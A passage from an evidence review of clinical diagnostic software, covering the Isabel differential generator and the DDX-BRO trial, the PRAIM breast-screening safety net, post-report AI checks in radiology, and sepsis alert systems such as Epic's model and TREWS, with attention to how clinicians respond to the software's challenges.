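Penda's tool reads the record automatically and flags anything that looks wrong. With Isabel Pro, a differential diagnosis generator from the British company Isabel Healthcare, a clinician types in the patient's findings and gets a list of diseases that could explain them. The query does not include the working diagnosis, so the program cannot challenge it directly. DDX-BRO, a randomised trial in four Swiss emergency departments, found no measurable improvement when doctors had the list.

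### How Isabel builds its list

Isabel orders its list by how closely each disease's usual presentation matches the findings entered, and by the patient's age, sex and region. Isabel Healthcare's *Isabel DDx FAQs* leaves the clinician to judge how probable each disease is, so a rare disease that matches well can appear above a common one that matches less well. The company suggests using the program when a patient isn't responding to treatment or something doesn't seem right, so its use again depends on the clinician having doubts.

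In the pneumonia example, pulmonary embolism would probably appear among dozens of other conditions, but the list would not show that pneumonia fails to explain the swollen leg. The list also depends on how the clinician words the findings. *Is language an issue?* (Marcin, Lüthi and colleagues, 2023) describes how the software looks up each phrase in a file of synonyms. If it finds no match, it drops small words such as "and", "is" and "no" and tries again. Dropping "no" could make the software treat an absent symptom as present.

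The same study tested the German version, which the Swiss trial used, on 50 textbook cases and 50 real emergency patients from Bern. The average list contained 38 diagnoses.

| Position of the correct diagnosis | Share of the 100 cases |
|---|---|
| Anywhere on the list | 82% |
| In the top 20 | 71% |
| In the top 10 | 61% |
| In the top 3 | 37% |

These figures probably overstate the program's performance. The researchers knew the correct diagnosis when they chose which symptoms to enter, and they had selected real patients whose emergency diagnosis was later confirmed. Even so, the correct diagnosis was on the list for only 76% of the real patients, compared with 88% of the textbook cases, a difference that could be due to chance.

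Software meant to prevent diagnostic errors has to work for patients whose doctors misdiagnosed them. Marcin and colleagues' study included 19 such patients, and Isabel listed the correct diagnosis for nine of them (47%), including four for whom it was in the top five. One of the nine had left the emergency department with a diagnosis of acute bronchitis but actually had a pulmonary embolism. The emergency doctors had not recorded the correct diagnosis for any of the nine, even as an alternative, so Isabel's list would at least have added a new possibility.

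### The DDX-BRO trial

Earlier research gave some reason to expect a benefit. *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators* (Riches, Panagioti and colleagues, 2016) pooled studies going back to 1975, many of them on programs no longer sold. The programs listed the correct diagnosis in 70% of cases, and Isabel did so in 89%. Clinicians' own diagnoses also improved slightly after they consulted a program, but only three of the 36 studies had used the software in real time. In two studies, clinicians ignored a correct suggestion, and in another they abandoned their own correct diagnosis in about 6% of cases after consulting an older program.

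Hautz, Marcin and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses*, tested Isabel on patients as they arrived. Their cluster-randomised crossover trial randomly assigned whole departments, rather than individual patients, to start with or without Isabel. Each department then alternated between the two over six periods between June 2022 and June 2023.

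The trial enrolled adults with abdominal pain, unexplained fever, fainting or vague complaints such as weakness. Marcin, Hautz and colleagues (2023) explain in the protocol, *Effects of a computerised diagnostic decision support tool on diagnostic quality*, that many diseases can cause these symptoms and that doctors have no agreed way of investigating them, whereas they do for chest pain. Nurses screened 15,845 people, and the analysis included 1,204, of whom 559 came during periods with Isabel and 645 during periods without it.

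During an Isabel period, a study nurse entered the patient's details and main symptom. A resident (a doctor in specialist training) took the history, examined the patient and added any findings that seemed relevant. The resident received the list before deciding on further tests. Nurses reminded residents who had not used the program. With or without Isabel, the resident discussed every patient with a senior emergency physician. Patients and the staff who assessed outcomes did not know whether the doctor had used Isabel.

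The main outcome, "diagnostic quality risk", combined four events, and a patient counted if any of them occurred.

| | With Isabel | Without Isabel | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unscheduled medical care within 14 days | 67 of 559 (12%) | 68 of 645 (11%) | 1.21 (0.84 to 1.74) |
| Diagnosis changed by day 14 | 41 of 556 (7%) | 60 of 640 (9%) | 0.73 (0.47 to 1.13) |
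| Unexpected intensive care within 24 hours | 0 | 1 | Too few to compare |
| Death within 14 days | 2 | 3 | Too few to compare |
| **Any of these** | **100 of 559 (18%)** | **119 of 645 (18%)** | **0.96 (0.71 to 1.30)** |

The paper's text gives 64 instead of 67 for unscheduled care with Isabel, but only 67 matches its stated 12%.

The risk was about 18% in both groups. The confidence interval includes both a useful benefit and a similar amount of harm. With Isabel, diagnoses changed less often and patients sought unscheduled care more often, but either difference could be due to chance.

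Within seven days, 10% of patients in the Isabel group had sought unscheduled care, compared with 7% of the others, a statistically significant difference that might suggest harm (odds ratio 1.60, 1.05 to 2.45). But this was one of 15 secondary comparisons with a reported significance test, and if they were independent, at least one would look significant by chance about half the time. The gap was also smaller at three days and at 14. Similar caution applies to a favourable result in women, whose diagnoses changed in 7% of cases with Isabel and 13% without. There was no such improvement in men.

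The planners had worried that long lists would prompt unnecessary tests. This doesn't seem to have happened, as scans, costs and length of stay did not differ significantly between the groups.

The title of the University of Bern's press release, *AI cannot prevent misdiagnoses*, goes well beyond these results. The trial tested one program, which matches symptoms against a database, and Hautz and colleagues suggest that software that explains its suggestions or prompts reflection might have a different effect.

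### Why the list may have made no difference

The list's accuracy limits how much it could have helped. Without Isabel, 9.4% of diagnoses changed within 14 days. If the program lists the correct diagnosis for 47% of such patients, as it did in the validation study, doctors who spotted and accepted every correct suggestion would avoid about 4.4 changed diagnoses per 100 patients, or about two if they read only the top five entries.

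The trial was designed to detect a fall of five percentage points in the combined outcome, from an expected 12%. The list could not have achieved a fall that large by correcting diagnoses, even if doctors had been perfectly attentive. Changed diagnoses fell by two points, as the calculation predicts for doctors who read only the top of the list, but the trial was too small to distinguish this fall from chance. These limits are rough because the 47% comes from 19 patients at one hospital. *Evaluation of medical decision support systems (DDX generators) using real medical cases* reports a similar figure, with Isabel and another generator identifying the expert's diagnosis in about half of the test cases.

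Clinicians' choice of findings may lower accuracy further. Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014) point out in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* that a doctor who already favours a diagnosis may not check for findings that conflict with it, or may treat an abnormal finding as normal. The list then reflects the doctor's bias. Even without a favoured diagnosis, small differences in a query can change the list. When the validation researchers translated the same queries from German into English, about a quarter of the diagnoses on each list changed. *Cracking the code*, a comparison of Isabel with case conferences on rare diseases, concludes that the program can help when clinicians filter what they enter. That is reasonable advice for an expert with an open mind, but a clinician affected by premature closure may leave out a conflicting finding, such as the swollen leg.

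The list may also have come too late. Doctors form their first hypotheses within seconds of meeting a patient, and the Swiss residents saw the list only after taking a history and examining the patient. But the evidence for showing it earlier is mixed. Hautz and colleagues cite a Canadian experiment as showing that students and doctors produced better lists of possible diagnoses when they used Isabel early. Patient Safety Learning's summary of the same experiment, *Should electronic differential diagnosis support be used early or late* (2021), reports that Isabel made a correct diagnosis more likely whether participants used it early or late. The study's registration, ISRCTN's *Reducing errors made by clinicians when making a diagnosis*, defines "early" as after the main complaint and "late" as after all the information was available, so the Swiss residents were somewhere in between.

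Doctors' failure to open the program explains little of the trial's result. They used it for all but 40 of the 559 patients, and excluding those 40 did not change the conclusion. That level of use depended on reminders from nurses. In an earlier trial that Kostopoulou and colleagues cite, junior doctors in children's clinics sought and read Isabel's advice only about 2% of the time.

Isabel did not broaden the differential diagnoses recorded at discharge. In the Isabel group, 79% of patients had no alternative diagnosis recorded, compared with 78% of the others. In an earlier experiment, *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system*, participants added at least one important diagnosis after consulting Isabel in 94 of 751 case episodes (12.5%). The Swiss residents may have considered extra conditions and ruled them out before discharge, or the senior physician may already have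 suggested the useful ones. The trial also logged what residents entered and what the program returned, which could show how often they passed over a correct suggestion. The main paper does not include that analysis, which is to be published separately.

The outcome measure could also have hidden a benefit. Reviewers read the full records of 50 patients who had the combined outcome and 50 who did not, and found a missed diagnostic opportunity in 54% of the first group and 4% of the second. Nearly half of the counted events therefore involved no missed opportunity that a list might have prevented.

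A changed diagnosis is a more direct measure, but it also has problems. Marcin, Werthmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Identification of diagnostic discrepancies as a quality assurance measure in emergency medicine*, report that two physicians judging the trial's diagnoses agreed only moderately on which had changed (a score of 0.4, compared with 0.23 for the raters in the Kenyan rollout study). The researchers also assumed that the diagnosis had not changed if a patient had no documented follow-up care, so an undiscovered error counted as a correct diagnosis.

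### Lists shown to doctors with simulated patients

Simulated patients remove some of these uncertainties because the researchers know the correct diagnosis and control when the doctor sees the list. Kostopoulou and colleagues randomly assigned 297 GPs in England to one of three groups. Each GP diagnosed nine computer-simulated patients and could request any information they wanted. One group had no list. Another saw a list of possible diagnoses after reading the patient's background and reason for the visit, before asking any questions. The last group gave a diagnosis first, then saw the diagnoses that the information they had gathered did not rule out. These GPs could then ask more questions and change their answer.

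GPs diagnosed 63% of cases correctly without a list, 69% with the early list and 65% with the late list. The improvement over no list was statistically significant for the early list (odds ratio 1.31, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.66) but not for the late list (1.10, 0.88 to 1.37). The paper does not report a direct comparison of the two lists, so the trial is better evidence that early suggestions help than that late ones don't. GPs with the early list did not measurably gather more information or take longer.

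One of the nine patients had a pulmonary embolism that could be mistaken for a chest infection, much like the patient in the pneumonia example. But the trial tested the lists under easier conditions than those in an emergency department. Two GPs had checked the lists, which averaged 17 diagnoses and always included the correct one. GPs in the early group had to keep the list on the screen for at least 20 seconds. In all nine cases, the correct diagnosis was also less common than its main competitor, so GPs risked little by moving away from the obvious answer. The trial therefore could not show how often a list would lead GPs to abandon a correct diagnosis of pneumonia.

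In *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues (2022) report three online experiments on how such lists work. They expected a list to make family physicians less certain of their first diagnosis and more willing to change it.

In the first experiment, 194 physicians each diagnosed two patients, using a list of alternative diagnoses for only one of them, and then received further, ambiguous information. Their certainty fell by 0.99 points on a ten-point scale with the list and 0.72 without it. They changed their diagnosis in 50% of cases with the list and 47% without it. Neither difference was significant.

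In the second study, 248 physicians saw a list of 12 diagnoses for one of their two patients and could request extra information that was meant to be neutral. Contrary to expectations, they rated this information as more supportive of their original diagnosis when they had seen the list, a statistically significant difference. They also changed their diagnosis less often, in 15% of cases with the list and 19% without it, but this difference could be due to chance.

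The researchers suspected that physicians were looking for their own diagnosis on the list and taking its presence as confirmation. For the third experiment, they recruited new physicians and removed the most likely diagnosis from the list. The table compares these physicians with those in the second experiment, counting only responses in which the physician's first diagnosis was the expected one.

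| | No list | List including the favoured diagnosis | List without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 200 | 191 | 190 |
| Average rise in certainty, in points | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| Changed their diagnosis | 18.0% | 9.4% | 18.9% |

Physicians who saw their favoured diagnosis on the list tended to become surer of it, but the differences in certainty were not significant. They changed their diagnosis significantly less often than physicians whose list omitted it, who changed theirs about as often as physicians did without a list.

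This suggests that a list can reassure physicians, but practice or fatigue could have contributed to the result, because physicians who saw the complete list were always on their second patient, while those who saw the shortened list had only one. The experiments also measured whether physicians changed their minds, but not whether they were right to do so. In interviews summarised by AHRQ PSNet, an American patient safety site, some emergency physicians thought that generated lists could reduce bias, while others thought they could introduce it.

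The most consistent finding, across all three experiments, was that physicians who started out more certain were less likely to change their diagnosis. In the second and third experiments, they also requested less information. A list that does not lower these physicians' certainty is therefore unlikely to help them.

### Offering alternatives and contesting a diagnosis

A clinician given a list from Isabel still has to find the relevant entry, notice which finding makes it relevant and decide that it fits better than the working diagnosis. At 38 diagnoses per patient, Isabel would produce about 3,800 suggestions for 100 patients in the Swiss trial. On the accuracy figures above, only four or five of these, about one in 900, would correctly replace a wrong diagnosis. A diagnosis checker that named pulmonary embolism and pointed to the swollen leg would do most of that searching for the clinician.

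DDX-BRO's failure to show a benefit is therefore weak evidence against challenges. It isn't evidence for them either, because none of these studies tested a message that disputed the doctor's diagnosis. Clinicians can easily skip an irrelevant entry on a long list, but a false challenge casts doubt on a correct diagnosis. None of the studies measured how often clinicians would abandon a correct diagnosis after such a challenge.

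The late list in the GP trial came closest to a challenge, since it appeared after the GP had committed to a diagnosis and named conditions still to be ruled out. Its gain of two percentage points could easily be due to chance. That result matters for a diagnosis checker, which also has to act late because it can't compare a diagnosis with the record until someone has entered one. But the late list did not identify any findings that the GP's diagnosis failed to explain, and identifying them may be more persuasive than naming other conditions.

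Kourtidis and colleagues' results also suggest leaving the working diagnosis off any list of alternatives, so that clinicians don't mistake its presence for confirmation. Isabel can't do this because its query doesn't include the working diagnosis, but a checker has the recorded diagnosis and could remove it.

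## Breast screening in Germany: a warning after the radiologist calls a scan normal

German breast screening has made large-scale use of a message that disputes a doctor's conclusion, something none of the Isabel studies tested. A radiologist reads a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) and records a verdict. If the verdict is "normal" but the software classifies the images as highly suspicious, a warning appears, challenging that working diagnosis. Vara, the Berlin company that makes the software, calls this the safety net.

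### How the warning works

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study of the software's use at 12 German screening sites. The national programme screens women aged 50 to 69 without symptoms. Two radiologists read each woman's images independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for further tests.

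The software scores each examination from 0 to 1 for two purposes. One model, tuned to miss as few cancers as possible, labels about 60% of examinations "normal" before anyone reads them. Another, tuned to avoid false alarms, picks out the most suspicious 1.5% for the safety net. The software does not classify the rest.

The radiologist first reads the unmarked images. Healthcare in Europe's *Mammography screening enhanced by AI* explains that the warning comes after the radiologist gives a rating of 1 (no finding) or 2 (a harmless finding) on BI-RADS, the standard scale for mammograms. A white square, pictured in Science News' *AI helps doctors detect more breast cancer in the largest real-world study*, shows where to look again. The radiologist can then change the verdict or reject the warning. Changing the verdict does not recall the woman, because the conference makes that decision.

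Vara chose the two-threshold design because its software was not good enough to classify every scan. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, tested an earlier version on past examinations from two sites that had supplied no training data. When the software classified every scan, it found 84.6% of the cancers, compared with 87.2% for a single radiologist, and raised more false alarms. When it classified only the scans on which its confidence was high and the radiologist read the rest, the combination found 2.6 percentage points more cancers than the radiologist alone, with fewer false alarms. Software that is less accurate than the doctor can therefore still issue useful challenges, if it issues them only when its confidence is high. But the test was a simulation that assumed radiologists would accept every warning.

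A threshold may also need adjusting when software moves to a new setting. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography software needed a new threshold when researchers ran it live at 12 British sites. In PRAIM, scores crossed the safety net's threshold about as often as intended.

### A comparison the radiologists shaped themselves

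The PRAIM study covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists between July 2021 and February 2023. For 260,739 of the women, at least one radiologist used Vara's viewer, and the other 201,079 formed the control group. Radiologists chose which viewer to use for each examination rather than having it assigned at random, and they could see the "normal" labels in their worklist before choosing.

Some radiologists used Vara's viewer to read the examinations labelled normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. The usual software had practical advantages, such as better zoom tools and easier sharing of marks at the conference, but switching moved suspicious scans into the control group. The researchers learned of this during data collection and had to change their analysis. The new method gave more weight to comparisons between examinations that had the same label and were read by the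 same radiologists.

| | With software, raw | Without, raw | With software, adjusted | Without, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Share of recalls that found cancer | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

After adjustment, detection was 17.6% higher with the software (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), and recalls were 2.5% lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The adjustment more than doubled the gain in detection. Without it, the software group had more recalls, and a smaller share of the women recalled had cancer. Some adjustment was clearly necessary, and the results were similar under several alternative methods. The researchers also applied their method to a placebo comparison, where there should have been no effect, and found a difference of only 0.8%. But the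 interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a fair amount of bias could remain.

MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, provides better evidence that software can raise detection. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that, among 105,915 women, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with software and 5.0 without. However, MASAI's software sorted scans for reading by one or two radiologists and supported them as they read. The trial did not test a warning that appears after a radiologist has called a scan normal.

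### One cancer for every eleven warnings

The safety net's own record is easier to follow than the comparison between groups.

| Step | Examinations | Share of warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Score above the threshold | 3,959 | |
| Warning shown | 2,233 | 100% |
| Radiologist accepted it | 1,077 | 48% |
| Woman recalled | 541 | 24% |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 | 9% |

Radiologists saw a warning in fewer than one in 100 examinations, and one in eleven warnings led to a cancer diagnosis. Of the women recalled after a radiologist accepted a warning, 38% had cancer, about twice the rate for recalls in general.

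Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 warnings that radiologists rejected concerned a real cancer, so the acceptance rates for correct and false warnings can only be estimated. If none did, radiologists accepted every correct warning and 43% of the false ones. If some did, they accepted a smaller share of the correct warnings and slightly more than 43% of the false ones.

Changing a right verdict does little harm here, although giving in to more than two fifths of false challenges would be alarming in most of medicine. By the first section's formula for net corrections, the safety net does more harm than good, because radiologists corrected 204 wrong verdicts and changed 873 apparently right ones. But the conference dismissed 536 of those 873 cases, and the other 337 women had further tests that found no cancer. Those tests can cause anxiety, and some women will have had a needle biopsy,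 but most people would accept those harms to find 204 cancers if treatment helped the women who had them.

Some of these 204 cancers would probably have been found without the warning, although Eisemann and colleagues write that they would have gone undetected. Each woman had two readers, and the published figures do not show how often the second had already called the scan suspicious. The adjusted difference between the groups, one extra cancer per 1,000 women, is compatible with all 204 being extra, but its confidence interval (0.3 to 1.7) is also compatible with fewer than half being extra.

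Another German study avoids this problem. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) had a rival program, Transpara, send the cases it rated most suspicious straight to the conference, whatever the two radiologists had decided. Among 15,356 women, it found ten cancers that both radiologists had missed, or 0.65 per 1,000. PRAIM's safety net was credited with 0.78 per 1,000, so many of those cancers would probably also have been missed without it.

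The numbers of extra conference cases and recalls were very different, though. Transpara added 861 cases to the conference, or 86 for each extra cancer, and added 149 recalls. Its threshold was much lower, so it flagged about 8% of all examinations, and no radiologist could reject a flag before it reached the conference. Asking the original reader first, as Vara does, filters out many false challenges, though it may also filter out some correct ones.

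### The label "normal"

Vara's other function labels scans as probably normal before radiologists read them. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on labelled scans, compared with 30 seconds on scans without a label. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the label could reduce unnecessary recalls by exploiting automation bias, but the same bias could make a radiologist miss a cancer.

The raw figures give some reason for concern. Radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations labelled normal in the software group, and 25 among the 107,164 in the control group that would have been labelled normal. At the control group's rate, the software group would have had about 36. The numbers are small, and the choice of viewer could explain the gap, so this is weak evidence at most. Radiologists recalled women with "normal" scans at least as often in the software group as in the control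 group.

The "normal" label does not seem to explain the gain in detection. When the researchers recalculated their results as if nobody had read the scans labelled normal, excluding any cancers found among them, detection was still 16.7% higher than in the control group. The extra cancers came from the other scans, where the safety net operates, although radiologists may also have read those more carefully because the label saved them time on the rest.

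### When a correct warning may not help

A biopsy can confirm the cancer that a warning pointed to, but it does not show that finding it helped the woman. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms or death, and finding one of these is called overdiagnosis. The cancer is real, unlike in a false alarm, but the woman may have surgery or radiotherapy she did not need. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports published estimates of how often overdiagnosis occurs, ranging from about 10% to more than 50%.

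The concern is greatest for ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells remain inside the milk ducts. Only some cases become invasive, according to *Artificial intelligence in the radiologic assessment of ductal carcinoma in situ*, but doctors often treat it much like invasive cancer. DCIS made up 61 of the safety net's 204 cancers (30%), compared with 17% of cancers in the control group. After adjustment, the software group had 0.6 more cases of DCIS and 0.4 more invasive cancers per 1,000 women, though the difference in invasive cancers could be due to chance. In Lehnen and colleagues' study, nine of the ten extra cancers were invasive, but all nine were a type that tends to grow slowly. The program gave low scores to several aggressive tumours that the radiologists caught.

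If early detection helped, fewer cancers should later be diagnosed between screening rounds. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports that MASAI had 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with software and 1.76 without, which is encouraging but not statistically significant. A panel writing in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* considers the extra cancers MASAI detected with software a genuine benefit because most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. PRAIM needs two to three years of follow-up to show whether early detection helped its own patients, and that should also show how many rejected warnings were right.

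### Checks made after the report is signed

Hospitals can also run the software after the radiologist has finished. One program looks for abnormalities in the scan, another extracts the findings from the written report, and the software flags any abnormality missing from the report. This avoids interrupting the radiologist's reading, but someone has to review the flags.

Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, ran such a check on 25,104 past chest X-rays from two Dutch hospitals. It flagged 5,289 of them (21%). A radiologist employed by the software company thought 47 of the flagged X-rays contained an important missed finding. The hospitals' own radiologists agreed about 35, or about one in every 151 flagged. Most of these missed findings were lung nodules.

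Many of the flags arose from the way doctors write reports. A report that said "known extensive disease" did not list every abnormality, so the software treated the unlisted ones as missed. The company's radiologist dismissed most flags on sight, averaging three seconds each, and nobody checked whether all those dismissals were correct. The whole review took under five hours, or roughly eight minutes per confirmed miss. That is surprisingly little time given how few flags were confirmed, and it was possible only because one person reviewed them in batches. Sending 5,289 flags one at a time to the radiologists who had signed the reports would soon have caused alert fatigue.

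Narrower checks do far better. In *Clinical Implementation of a Combined Artificial Intelligence and Natural Language Processing* (2023), Cavallo, de Santo and colleagues looked only for unreported lung nodules of 6 to 30 millimetres on emergency CT scans. *Cross-Check QA* (2023) describes a check for bleeding in the skull, broken necks and pulmonary embolism. It flagged a scan only if the report was negative, the software strongly disagreed, and the radiologist had never opened the software's result. Because of the last condition, radiologists didn't have to argue again about results they had already considered.

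| Check | Scans or patients | Flags | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM safety net | 260,739 | 2,233 | 204 cancers | 9% |
| Transpara as third reader | 15,356 | 861 | 10 cancers | 1% |
| Chest X-ray reports | 25,104 | 5,289 | 35 findings | 0.7% |
| Lung nodules on CT | 19,246 | 50 | 34 amended reports | 68% |
| Three emergencies on CT | 111,674 | 46 | 26 missed diagnoses | 57% |

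The rows are not quite comparable because a cancer proved by biopsy is a stricter standard than a second radiologist's agreement. A high share also does not show how many misses a check failed to catch.

In a more recent study of this kind, *Large-scale AI-guided liver malignancy diagnosis*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a program called LiON alongside routine CT reading for 10,333 patients. According to the trial's registration, reproduced by Syfrah (2025), radiologists at a hospital in Shenyang, China, read the scans as usual, and the next day a senior radiologist reviewed any disagreement between their report and the software. This process found 51 overlooked lesions, 15 of them malignant, or about one overlooked malignancy for every 690 patients. Radiologists amended 37 reports and referred 22 cases to a team of specialists, and treatment changed for some patients.

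The study's abstract doesn't give the number of disagreements the senior radiologist had to review, so the number of lesions found per flag is unknown. The study also had no comparison group, and doctors might have found some of the lesions at a later scan anyway. The same hospital has registered a randomised trial of 40,000 patients, listed on Tundra Space as *Pragmatic RCT of AI-Assisted Reading for Malignant Hepatic Lesions on CE-CT*. Radiologists will save their own assessment before they see the software's, and must record whether they accept each important suggestion, which would let researchers properly measure how often suggestions are accepted.

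### Why scans suit challenges, and what other diagnoses lack

These checks have advantages that a general diagnosis checker would lack. Each addresses one or a few defined questions, such as whether a mammogram shows cancer. The software and the radiologist work from the same images, which do not change during a disagreement. A biopsy, another scan or the next screening round can often show which was right. German screening also had a conference for settling disagreements long before the software was introduced. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, likewise separates finding things in images from open-ended diagnosis, and places breast screening among the areas with the strongest evidence of benefit.

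Challenging a diagnosis is much harder in the general case, such as that of the patient with recorded pneumonia and a swollen leg. Dozens of conditions could explain the symptoms. The record may not mention the leg, or the clinician may know something that isn't in the record. A CT scan could settle whether the patient has an embolism, but the clinician is confident of pneumonia and has not ordered one. The check for missed embolisms on CT could not help this patient, because it can only challenge the reading of an existing scan.

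The two cases also involve different kinds of error. Topff and colleagues note that 60% to 80% of errors in radiology are failures to see something. Their software would not have alerted a radiologist who described a nodule but wrongly called it harmless. The clinician in the pneumonia example may well have seen the swollen leg and explained it away. Challenging that explanation requires an argument about what the swelling means, which a white square around the leg does not provide.

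A diagnosis checker could still meet some of these conditions. It could check for one thing, such as signs of a clot in a patient with recorded pneumonia, and alert the clinician only when the evidence is strong. It could also suggest a test that would settle the diagnosis, so that a clinician who accepts a false alert orders a scan instead of the wrong treatment. The threshold for an alert should be higher than in breast screening, because a CT scan for embolism exposes the patient to radiation and is therefore more harmful than sending a mammogram to a conference.

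## Sepsis alerts in American hospitals: alert fatigue and trust

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early antibiotics save lives, so many American hospitals run software that scores every patient's risk and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. These alerts have few of the advantages that make breast screening suitable for challenging a clinician's diagnosis. The patient's condition can change by the hour, no biopsy can show whether the clinician or the alert was correct, and experts disagree about which patients have sepsis.

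A sepsis alert can challenge the working diagnosis without naming it. If the patient's chart says "dehydration", the alert implies that the team may be missing something dangerous. If the team is already giving antibiotics for sepsis, the same alert is accurate but useless. Evaluations of these systems therefore also need to count how many of the correct alerts were for patients whose sepsis clinicians had not yet recognised.

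A sepsis alert can also make a clinician more confident in a wrong diagnosis. In the pneumonia example, the patient's fast pulse might raise the sepsis score, and some models also count an antibiotic order as a sign of sepsis. The antibiotics prescribed for pneumonia could then help trigger a sepsis alert in a patient who has a clot.

### Epic's first model

Epic Systems supplies medical record software to 42% of the American acute care market, according to TechTarget. In 2018 Epic released the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of hospitals adopted. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* describes a 2021 outside test of the model on more than 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

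The model flagged 18% of those stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 in which the patient had sepsis. Its sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases it flagged, was 33%, and its positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who had sepsis, was 12%. Of the 843 patients it flagged correctly, clinicians treated 660 with timely antibiotics. The other 183, about one for every 38 patients flagged, did not receive timely antibiotics.

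A later Michigan study explains how a model this weak could have looked good to its developer. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined 77,582 hospital stays and varied which of the model's scores they counted. The table uses the AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5.

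| Scores counted | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those that also came before any sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. When the researchers removed the scores that came after those orders, the model did no better than chance. Much of its apparent skill came from following the clinicians. The last row may slightly understate the model's skill, since records hold less information early in a stay, and a doctor who orders a lactate test (a blood test used to look for sepsis) may only partly suspect sepsis. But the model failed in the period before doctors had acted, when a challenge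 is most useful.

### TREWS at Johns Hopkins

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which ran in five hospitals in the university's health system. When TREWS issues an alert, a doctor or other senior clinician can open its analysis and record whether they think the patient has sepsis. These records make it one of the few systems with good data on how clinicians respond to correct and incorrect alerts.

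*Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021), a preprint of a paper published in 2022, covers two years of use of the TREWS sepsis alert system. TREWS flagged 6.7% of 469,419 patient encounters and caught 82% of the sepsis cases. Clinicians recorded a judgement on 89% of the alerts, and on 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they judged.

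That 38% measures agreement, and clinicians can agree with a wrong alert. The researchers also identified sepsis afterwards from the records, which allows a rough estimate of how often the clinicians were right.

| Clinician's judgement | Sepsis, from the records | No sepsis, from the records | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 5,388 | 5,256 | 10,644 |
| Dismissed | about 2,200 | about 15,400 | 17,599 |
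| **Share confirmed** | **71%** | **about 25%** | **38%** |

If confirming an alert counts as uptake, clinicians took up 71% of correct challenges and about 25% of false ones. They could clearly tell the two apart, though far from perfectly. Some confirmations of false alerts may have been sensible at the time, because the patients looked septic but turned out not to be.

Patients with sepsis whose clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours had their first antibiotic ordered a median of 1.85 hours sooner, after adjustment, than patients whose clinicians dismissed the alert or did not respond to it. The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a companion study of 6,877 patients whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics, and counts it among the studies that reported effects on mortality as well as on treatment.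 The companion study was a cohort study, with no random assignment of patients or clinicians, although Mirugwe (2026) calls it a trial in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*.

The distinction matters because both results compare clinicians who responded promptly with clinicians who did not. Suppose the alert has no effect, and patients with an obvious infection get antibiotics within an hour while patients with a confusing illness wait four. If clinicians quickly confirm the alerts on the obvious cases and dismiss the others, prompt confirmation will appear to get patients treated three hours sooner. Something like this happened at Johns Hopkins, where clinicians were more likely to dismiss an alert on a septic patient if the patient lacked the typical symptoms or was severely ill in other ways, or if the alert came in the evening or at night. The researchers adjusted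 for what was in the record, but they couldn't adjust for how worried the doctor was, which the record doesn't include.

Part of the 1.85-hour gap also comes from how the groups were defined, because a doctor who has just recorded that a patient does not have sepsis is unlikely to order antibiotics for it. The gap shrank to 1.12 hours when Henry and colleagues instead grouped patients by whether a doctor had evaluated the alert promptly, regardless of whether the doctor confirmed or dismissed it. One of the study's two senior researchers is also affiliated with Bayesian Health, which sells the commercial version.

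### How the current versions perform

Epic replaced its sepsis model in 2022 with a version that hospitals can tune on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. It outperformed the original at every site and on every measure, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. The AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had acted, whereas the first version's performance had dropped sharply under that restriction.

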